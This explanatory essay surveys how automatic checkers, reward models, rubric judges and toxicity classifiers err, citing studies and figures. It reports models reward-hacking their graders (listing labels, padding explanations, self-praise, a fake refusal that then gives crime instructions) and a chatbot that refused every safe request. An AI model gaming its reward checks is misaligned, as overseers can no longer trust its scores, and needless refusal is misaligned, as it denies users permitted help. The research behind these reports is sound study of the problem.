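The number of questions an error affects also matters. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one chosen wrong answer per problem. At the start, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. This share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, but ended at 16% on average when all 64 problems shared the same one, with individual runs ranging from 2% to 56%.

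The checker accepted the same number of wrong answers in both cases. The results differed because all the problems train the same network. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes the network more likely to give it on every problem, and rejecting it has the opposite effect. If the checker accepts an answer on only one problem, rejections on the other 63 therefore counteract that acceptance. This may be why a meaningless output is so dangerous, since a reviewer that accepts it on many different questions reinforces it each time. The size of the effect, and whether exploitation rose above its starting level, depended on how fast the network learned.

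Developers can't tell from a checker's verdicts alone whether it is accepting wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) by comparing a situation where every accepted answer is right with one where some are wrong but the checker gives the same verdicts. The training records look the same in both, so any alarm based only on those records will go off equally often. Developers need an independent source of correct labels, such as people who audit a sample of accepted answers. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as that source in their experiments.

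### Bugs in hand-written checkers

Hand-written checkers can also accept wrong answers. One of the four configurations that Xin tested treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. This rule is short and readable, but it accepts whole numbers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is a whole number of 10,000 or more. For example, it rejects 9,998 when the correct answer is 9,999, but accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000.

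Fuzzing can find such bugs before training by generating many unusual inputs and looking for ones that a checker handles wrongly. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) planted typical programming mistakes in checkers for mathematics, tool calls and code, and compared each with a stricter version. The faulty checkers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong answers respectively, and the strict ones accepted none. Simple search programs that received only the reward quickly found the weaknesses. Since Ray planted the bugs, these percentages don't show how common such bugs are in real checkers.

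Ray also tested the real Math-Verify library, which accepted 10 of 60 answers that counted as wrong. All ten contained the correct value but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the instructions required. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for Math-Verify.

Models exploit real hand-written checkers too. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tested only whether a response gave the right labels, and on up to 74% of the hard tasks one trained model listed the labels instead of inferring the rule. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar exploitation when a formula scored models' explanations.

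But a faulty checker doesn't always lead to exploitation. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained one small coding model against about three hand-written tests per task and an identical model against about 100 automatically generated ones. The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, however, the model trained on them was only 0.20 points worse, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points. The share of rewards that went to faulty programs didn't grow during 400 steps of training.

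The multiplication experiment may explain why the result differs from that of the fine-tuned reviewer. Each set of weak tests accepts its own wrong programs, so perhaps no single output earns reward across many tasks. Li and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis for why studies of reward hacking disagree. Zhang's models were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might find exploits that these missed.

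A bug in code is usually easier to fix than a weakness in a trained reviewer. In the mathematics checker Ray built, requiring a marked final answer cut wrong acceptances from 83% to 23%, and tightening the numerical comparison removed the rest on the test cases. Gupta and Joshi report a comparable attempt to repair a language-model judge by fine-tuning it on known exploits. Over ten training runs, wrong acceptances fell from an average of 655 to 42, and none of the runs collapsed. But a new search found other exploits, which still worked 9–31% of the time.

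### What developers did in practice

DeepSeek used both rules and trained models to judge answers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month before the R1 paper, recommends rules wherever possible because they resist manipulation, but describes using a trained model to compare free-form answers with a reference. For R1, the developers used reward models for general questions, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because more steps might have led to reward hacking.

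Later systems often combined rules and models, as Huang and colleagues did. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which also uses a small model to check only the answers that the rules reject. TinyV improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step, but its developers didn't report how often the model accepts wrong answers, which the rules rarely did.

*Gaia2* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent in training learned to produce outputs that a language model wrongly accepted. The benchmark's checker used this model to judge the parts of the task that code couldn't. The developers added a check on output style, which stopped the exploitation in their later experiments.

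*AutoVerifier* (2026) tries to keep the advantages of readable rules by storing what it learns from a checker's recurring errors in a form that people can inspect and edit. It did better than earlier checkers on four benchmarks. The fine-tuned reviewer also did better on fixed data before a model trained against it, so the benchmark results alone don't show how well AutoVerifier would work during training.

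## Scoring open-ended answers: written rubrics and learned reward models

Answer checkers need a reference answer, and many requests don't have one. Two good replies to a question about a child's fever may have almost no sentences in common, and a bad reply may contain every fact in the good ones plus one dangerous mistake. Teachers face the same problem when they mark essays, and often use a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. AI developers write similar instructions for the people who compare their models' answers. They then train a reward model, which scores the quality of an answer with a single number, to predict those people's choices. Developers can't check the reward model against a complete specification, because nobody can state the right score for every possible answer.

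### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for such choices, gives the probability that the rater prefers answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the reward model's score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until the choices in their data become as probable as possible.

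The raters' instructions affect the reward model only through these choices. Developers can no longer see which criterion an answer failed or how much each criterion counts. To change a rule, they have to collect or relabel comparisons and retrain the reward model.

A reward model can also fail to learn the rules its human raters followed. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI. Raters followed detailed instructions on when a chatbot should refuse a request, but the chatbot trained on their comparisons refused every safe request in the test set. The data included a refusal ranked as a bad answer for only a third of the safe requests. The reward model was therefore trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and it scored refusing a safe request almost as highly as helping. Safety comparisons made up just 1%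 of its training data. The researchers had to add bad refusals by hand and train a second reward model.

### How far a learned score can be pushed

Even a good reward model only approximates true quality, and training searches for answers that the model scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this search affects true quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the one this model scored higher was labelled as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised answers against the smaller models, and recorded the large model's "gold" scores for those answers.

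They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score from the small reward model. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. For both, Gao and colleagues defined the distance from the original model as

d = √KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved. For best-of-n selection, KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of 5.9 and a d of 2.4. These curves fitted the gold score:

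best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the gain disappears. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n selection. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. It falls back to its starting value at d = 5. The small reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score won't notice that the gold score has peaked.

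Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Developers can use the curves to predict an average, but only after fitting the constants to their own setup, and the curves guarantee nothing about an individual answer. The experiment also leaves out mistakes by human raters, since the large model's score was correct by definition.

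*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

More training data raises the achievable true score only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a stand-in with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score they could reach grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 25%. The exact form is uncertain, because log M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward models, but M and √M fitted much worse.

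Aouad and colleagues also proved an upper limit in a simplified model, where the quality of each answer is a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If training may move the model by at most K, measured as KL, the average gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. If pM is 1,000, the second term in the brackets is 7.6. Allowing a KL above 7.6 then can't raise the limit, and it gives the model more room to exploit the reward model's errors. Their experiments selected among answers that a model had already written, so they didn't test this limit in actual training.

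### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

After the problem with refusals, Mu and colleagues put the rules back into the score. They split the policy into propositions with yes-or-no answers, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user's request". Written rules state which combinations are ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each kind of request. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability φ that each proposition is true, and a program adds these to the ordinary reward model's score:

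total = reward model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

There are 18 to 23 such terms, depending on the kind of request (some are probabilities for whole combinations). A program fits the weights w so that the totals rank example answers in the order the rules require, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Anyone can read a rubric's criteria and weights, but the score still depends on a model's estimate of whether an answer meets each criterion. Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to clear instructions for a crime and 0.5 to a short refusal, and the rubric adds 1.5 for refusing and subtracts 2 for disallowed content. If the grader is right about both answers, the instructions score 0 and the refusal scores 2.0. Now suppose an answer begins "I can't help with that" but then gives the instructions, and the reward model also gives it 2.0. If the grader estimates a 90% chance that this is a refusal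 and a 20% chance that it contains disallowed content, the total is 2.0 + (0.9 × 1.5) − (0.2 × 2) = 2.95, so the harmful answer scores higher than the real refusal.

That judgment depends heavily on the grader. On answers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the four sizes of grader were right about 44%, 68%, 75% and 94% of the time, from smallest to largest. Using the largest, Mu and colleagues compared three chatbots in a test with human evaluators:

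| Safety training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human comparisons, after the repair | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it gives harmful answers and needless refusals equal weight. A developer who worries much more about harmful answers would prefer the chatbot trained on human comparisons. On unsafe requests from real conversations, 99.8% of that chatbot's answers contained no disallowed content, compared with 96.0% for the one trained with rule-based rewards.

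Rule-based rewards are easier to edit. Researchers can improve the grader's instructions without collecting new comparisons, and the change applies to every answer it scores afterwards. But the grader may not follow the new instructions, as happened when *Jev-Guard* shortened a data-retention limit. The chatbot must also be retrained before its behaviour changes.

### A rubric for each question

OpenAI's propositions cover refusals and style, which are similar from one request to the next. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to medicine and science by giving every question its own rubric. A language model wrote most of the rubrics, usually from a reference answer, but people could still read the criteria. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

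In one example, a patient has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria. Two are essential (weight 1.0 each), three are important (0.7 each), one is optional (0.3) and one is a pitfall to avoid (0.9), for a total weight of 5.3.

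Suppose an answer applies the formula, uses the patient's data correctly, and recommends all 780 units at once. It meets one essential criterion and one important one, so it scores 1.7/5.3, or 32%. Another criterion requires the steps of the calculation followed by the lower, safer dose. A careless judge might give credit for the steps alone, which would raise the score to 45%. Even the correct score is above zero, so training will make this dangerous answer more likely if the other answers in the group score lower.

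Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their best rubric method improved results over a judge that simply rated answers from 1 to 10, by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini also scored the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% may come from the model learning what this judge rates highly, a concern that applies much less to the science test.

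A separate HealthBench experiment suggests that much of the benefit came from the reference answers. Training with plain ratings led to a score of 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and turning the reference answer into a rubric raised it to 35.9%. Training with rubrics written by physicians did about as well, at 34.8%.

The best method also showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating, with no visible weights. This worked better than adding up the scores for each criterion using fixed weights. Leaving the pitfalls out of the rubric made no difference to the result. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because it is hard for a language model to predict which mistakes an answer will contain.

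Developers now use rubrics even where answer checkers work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning behind a correct final answer.

### Bad judging and bad criteria

A rubric score can mislead because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They trained models on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

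To measure bad judging, the researchers checked every 25 training steps what share of the model's newly credited criteria the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria, which gave little indication that most of the later credit would be false.

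Many of the false credits resembled the one in the bicarbonate example. In 36% of cases the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35% it gave credit for something the answer implied but didn't state, and in 29% for something on a related topic. These shares were almost the same for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors of this kind. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports more extreme cases, in which judges gave high scores for empty assurances and general safety advice. The score could stay high even after the researchers deleted the content the criterion required.

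Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give more direct evidence that bad judging causes harm. They kept the rubrics fixed and added a bonus to the score for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a model rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, while one trained without the bonus scored 47.4. The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, so a short trial run could have missed it.

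A better judge didn't solve the other problem, which is that a rubric can favor answers people wouldn't otherwise prefer. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel compare the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model. Panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions, but without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise.

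The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% to criteria that checked whether it avoided something bad or whether a claim was true. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might be wrong or long-winded. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the other criteria fell slightly. Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

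This link is a correlation, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't rebalance a rubric and retrain. They also ran each setup only once. The panel's judgments without a rubric also come from models, which could be biased against long answers. Still, a weak judge's mistakes can't explain why the panel preferred the original model, because the panel itself made both comparisons.

Developers can look for bad judging by having a stronger model rescore some answers during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends watching whether the gap between the two judges' scores grows, because a constant bias in either judge affects the size of the gap but doesn't make it grow over time. But if both judges use the same rubric, this test can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

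### An experiment with an exact reward

All these studies use one model's judgments to check another's. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this by choosing a task where a program can compute the true score. Their access policies control whether an AI agent may use a tool, based on ten features such as the user's role, the destination, and whether a message contains personal data. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can try them all and find which features determine each decision.

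The trained model had to explain a decision in a few sentences. Suppose a policy blocks an intern from sending a file to a public website, and would do so whatever the values of the other eight features. The role and the destination are then a sufficient reason, and a minimal one if neither would be enough alone. The exact score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers.

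The researchers then degraded this scorer in seven ways. One version checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Another, the sufficiency scorer, measured how far the cited features sufficed to determine the decision, and a third measured recall alone. A fourth misread cited features at random, a fifth merged similar features, and a sixth used a policy with one rule missing. The seventh used a language model to find the cited features.

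Training against the sufficiency scorer lowered the true score on 96 test cases from 0.731 to 0.667, even though the scorer's average was 0.940. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features, because citing more features can never make an explanation less sufficient. One explanation cited eight features, including all three that mattered, so its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1. Its true score was 0.55, but the sufficiency scorer gave it 1.00. The explanations didn't get longer, so a check on length wouldn't have caught the padding.

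### Selection error

Arunkumar and colleagues looked for a way to predict such failures before training. For 60 cases, they wrote explanations of known quality, including accurate, incomplete and padded ones. They calculated each scorer's selection error, which is the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half an error. Suppose three explanations have true scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and a scorer gives them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1. It puts one of the three pairs in the wrong order, so its selection error is 1/3. If it gave all three 0.5, its selection error would be 1/2, the same as choosing at random.

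The order of the scores matters because the training method compares each answer with others in its group. Subtracting 0.2 from every score has no effect on training, but scoring bad answers above good ones trains the model to give bad answers.

| Scorer used in training | Selection error | True score after training (start: 0.731) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | 0.714 |
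| Sufficiency | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| 15% of features misread | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| One rule missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Similar features merged | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |

Where two scores are given, the researchers trained twice. Every scorer with a selection error below 0.1 led to results close to the exact scorer's. The decision-only scorer had the highest selection error but did less damage than several others, because it usually gave every explanation in a group the same score, so the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps. For the same amount of selection error reaching the model, scorers that tended to score too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that tended to score too low.

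The researchers ran a first version of this check before any training and found almost the same selection error for the sufficiency scorer, 0.208. The figures in the table come from a second version that also covers the language-model judge. The researchers ran this version after the first group of training runs, so its close fit to those runs isn't a successful prediction.

The language-model judge did no measurable harm, but its task was easy. It only identified which features an explanation cited, and a formula handled the rest of the scoring. The researchers also trained with it only once. Judging whether medical advice is complete leaves much more opportunity for error.

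A scorer with a missing rule can work well in training and still be a bad filter. In one policy, omitting a single rule changed 10.1% of all decisions, or about 12,600 combinations. A filter without that rule would give the wrong verdict on each of them. But a missing rule rarely changed which of two explanations scored higher, so training against scorers with one rule missing did little or no harm.

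Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and other settings. Training with the sufficiency scorer lowered quality in all ten repeat runs, though the loss was clearly larger than chance in only seven. The losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs, and several planned tests did not explain the difference. Developers can therefore use selection error as a warning sign about a scorer, but they can't yet use it to predict how much quality training will lose. The experiments trained only models of about four billion parameters, on the narrow task of explaining access decisions.

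Medical advice has no exact score, but developers can build pairs of answers in which they know which one is better. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that medical practitioners had approved, made a deliberately worse copy of each, and counted how often a judge scored the approved answer higher. Giving the judge a rubric improved its accuracy at every model size they tried. Such a test measures selection error only for the kinds of mistake that its developers thought to add. For example, it would reveal a judge's preference for long, padded answers only if some of the worse copies were long and padded.

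## Content moderation: word lists replaced by toxicity classifiers

The simplest way for a website to keep abuse out of its comments is to block any comment that contains a word on a list. Many publishers now use a toxicity classifier, a model trained on comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. As with open-ended answers, nobody can write down the right verdict for every comment, because it often depends on who is speaking to whom and reasonable people disagree about it.

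### What a word list guarantees

A word list catches every comment that contains a listed string. A moderator can tell the commenter which word caused the block, and deleting an entry affects only comments that contain that word. But these guarantees apply only to strings, and whether a comment is abusive depends on its meaning. A program that looks for "hate" anywhere in a text will block "whatever", while one that looks only for whole words will miss "hateful".

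Suppose a word list contains only "queer", "scum" and "hate". The table shows which of five sentences it would flag. The sentences are based on test cases from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of tests for hate-speech classifiers. The last column shows how often Perspective API, a classifier run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, correctly classified sentences of the same kind in December 2020.

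| Sentence | Right verdict | Word list | Perspective right on similar sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| I had this queer feeling we were being watched. | Allow | Block | 63% |
| Statements like "immigrants are scum" are deeply hurtful. | Allow | Block | 16% |
| No Muslim deserves to die. | Allow | Allow | 4% |
| I live with two Muslims. | Allow | Allow | 84% |
| I haet immigrants. | Block | Allow | 89% |

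The list gets three of the five wrong, but anyone who has read it can predict all five results. Perspective handled the misspelling much better, but it also blocked nearly every sentence that negated a hateful statement, which nobody would have predicted from its description.

### A rule that nobody wrote

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains why early versions of a classifier at Jigsaw gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The training data consisted of 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles, and people had labelled each comment as toxic or not.

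The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that share also holds for the training data, the proportion of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was about

(0.03 × 0.096) / 0.005 = 58%

A classifier that treated the word itself as a sign of toxicity would therefore have been right more often than not, and its training data had too few harmless uses for it to learn that the word could be harmless.

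To measure this bias, Dixon and colleagues generated 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, by inserting identity words into templates such as "I hate all ___" and "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". An unbiased classifier would have the same false-alarm rate for every identity word, so they added up the differences between each word's rate and the overall rate.

They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words, and retrained. The sum of the differences fell from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding 4,620 random passages instead didn't reduce the sum (77.72). A sum over about 50 words can't exceed 50, so these totals presumably combine the ten training runs of each version. If so, the average difference fell from about 15 percentage points to between 10 and 11. The classifier still ranked ordinary toxic comments above harmless ones about as well as before.

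A moderator can remove "gay" from a word list in seconds, and the word then has no effect. With the classifier, the researchers had to identify the affected words, collect thousands of examples and retrain the model, and about 70% of the unevenness still remained.

### Testing a classifier function by function

An average error rate wouldn't have revealed this bias. Röttger and colleagues therefore wrote a separate test for each thing a hate-speech classifier should be able to do. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Of the 29 tests, 18 contain hateful sentences and 11 contain harmless ones that resemble them. The tests contain 3,728 sentences in all, and at least four of five annotators agreed with each sentence's label.

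Perspective correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful sentences but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. Among sentences with swear words, it correctly classified 100% of the hateful ones and 98% of the harmless ones, so it wasn't simply reacting to rude words. But it correctly classified only 28% of sentences with reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use about themselves. Another classifier, built on the language model BERT, correctly classified 35% of the sentences that mentioned women and 69–74% of the same sentences about other groups.

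Results like these give engineers something close to a readable rule, such as "this classifier blocks people who quote hate speech in order to condemn it". Engineers can write a test for each rule they care about and rerun it after every change. They need to compare a classifier's results on harmless sentences with its results on similar hateful ones. SiftNinja, a commercial classifier, correctly allowed 96% of the harmless sentences with a negation, but only because it flagged almost nothing. It caught 3% of the hateful sentences with a negation.

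Passing a test proves less than failing one because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, a good result shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. Perspective flagged all 133 direct threats, which by the rule of three would put its miss rate below 2.3% if the sentences were independent tests. But they appear to come from 19 templates, each filled in with seven groups. If the verdict never depends on the group, there are only 19 independent tests, and the upper bound on the miss rate is about 15%.

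Even this bound applies only to threats worded much like the 19. A guarantee for every wording in a stated range would require a formal proof, which researchers have attempted for some toxicity classifiers. Röttger and colleagues also left out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. The tests therefore cover only cases that people can judge easily.

### The same tests on newer models

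Classifiers handle negation better than they did in 2020, but they still misclassify most sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran HateCheck on three language models that were given a definition of hate speech but no special training. Llama-3 misclassified about 37% of the harmless sentences containing a negation and Flan-T5 about 22%, compared with 96% for Perspective in 2020. On the sentences with condemned quotations, the three models were wrong 77–94% of the time, no clear improvement on Perspective's 84%.

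The bias against identity words has also persisted. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024, partly with Dixon's templates. It replaced words for majority groups with words for minorities and compared the scores. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service. In another test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Only 200 of the statements were toxic, so the service wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

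A learned filter can also miss words that a list would catch. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) provides similar tests for Southeast Asian languages. In one set, OpenAI's o3 recognised 95% of statements that dehumanised a group but only 45% of hateful uses of slurs. A moderator who knows the local slurs could put them on a list and catch every one that is spelled as listed.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared 13 models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Llama and Mistral-7B both flagged a harmless coming-out sentence, much like the one Dixon and colleagues had reported nine years earlier. GPT-5.4 mini did better, flagging 9.7% of the harmless items and missing 19.4% of the harmful ones.

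Those rates would still be a problem on a real website, where most comments are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 comments were harmful, a filter with GPT-5.4 mini's rates would catch about 81 of them but also flag 960 harmless comments, so only 8% of the flagged comments would be harmful.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested Perspective, GPT-5.1 and several open models on real tweets, and similarly found that fully automatic moderation would either remove large amounts of harmless content or miss much of the hate speech. The classifiers trained for the task ranked hateful tweets near the top, so human moderators could review those first. But in a simulation with the numbers of moderators that platforms report, this cut users' exposure to hateful tweets by only 24.5%.

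### What retraining breaks

Language changes, so developers have to update both kinds of filter. Adding a word to a list can change verdicts only on comments containing that word, and only from "allow" to "block". A moderator can therefore see every effect in advance by searching old comments for the word. Retraining a classifier can change the verdict on any comment, in either direction.

The changes that matter most are negative flips, where the old model was right and the new one is wrong. Suppose the old classifier is right about 900 of 1,000 test comments. The new one corrects 50 errors and introduces 30, so it is right about 920. Researchers express the 30 negative flips in three ways:

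- *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides them by all the test items, which gives a negative flip rate of 3%. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applies the same measure to text classifiers.
- *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides them by the items that the old model got right, which gives 3.3%.
- *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate. The result is 37.5%, the share of the new model's errors that the old one didn't make.

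The last figure is the most useful to a moderator who has to explain why the new filter blocks comments the old one allowed. Keeping the old examples in the training data doesn't solve the problem. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that retraining on the old and new data together improves accuracy but still causes many negative flips.

All three measures require correct labels and access to both versions of the model. Perspective's users often had neither. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a log of changes. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The collection's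 original labels came from Perspective, so the comparison can't show which version was right.

### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective has been free since 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day from customers including the New York Times. It will shut down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a separate tool as one reason for the shutdown and offers no direct help with moving to another service. In February, Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for larger quotas.

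Thresholds don't carry over between models, so a site that blocks comments scoring above 0.7 will need a new number. Even with Perspective, 0.7 never meant that 70% of such comments were toxic. Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless. Suppose that a score of 0.7 really did mean a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset. On a site where 5% of comments are toxic, the odds would be

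(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.12

which is a chance of about 11%. Each site therefore had to find a suitable threshold by testing it on its own comments, and any such threshold may have stopped working when Jigsaw retrained the model.

Until the end of December, a site can test a replacement in shadow mode against Perspective. After that, it can compare the replacement only with the Perspective scores it saved. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* provides scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will let developers compare new classifiers with Perspective, but not on a particular site's comments.

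Switching to another classifier may not prevent this from happening again. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI offers its free moderation service under a name that always refers to the latest model, so its behaviour may change without notice. Users can keep Detoxify, an open classifier, on their own computers, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and therefore reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Open models such as Llama Guard take a written policy as part of their input, but each site then has to write the policy and track its versions.

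Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. An insult after that point had no effect on the score, whereas a word list covers the whole comment.

### Reasons and error rates under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose some of the information a classifier doesn't provide by itself. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post for being illegal or against its terms must give a statement of reasons, including any use of automated means. According to the European Commission, platforms must also report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must break down the accuracy figures by official language.

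A statement of reasons gives the user less information than a word list could, because it doesn't have to identify what in the post led the classifier to flag it. It may cite the platform's terms and mention that software made the decision. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites earlier studies in which platforms often didn't even specify which of their terms a post had broken.

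Trujillo and colleagues examined 630 million statements of reasons from eight platforms and the first reports in the EU's standard format, both covering the second half of 2025. The platforms themselves calculated the overall precision and recall of their automated moderation. Low precision means that many flags were false alarms, and low recall means that the system missed many violations.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
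|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100.0% | 96.0% | 52.0% |
| Instagram | 100.0% | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| LinkedIn | 99.0% | 98.0% | 87.0% |
| Pinterest | 92.0% | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| Snapchat | 84.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's recall implies that its system missed 9,985 of every 10,000 rule-breaking posts, even though its accuracy was 98.9%. If all three figures come from the same sample, nearly all the errors were misses, and about 1.1% of the posts broke the rules. A system that flagged nothing would then also be 98.9% accurate. The other platforms may have used different samples and definitions, so the table isn't a reliable ranking.

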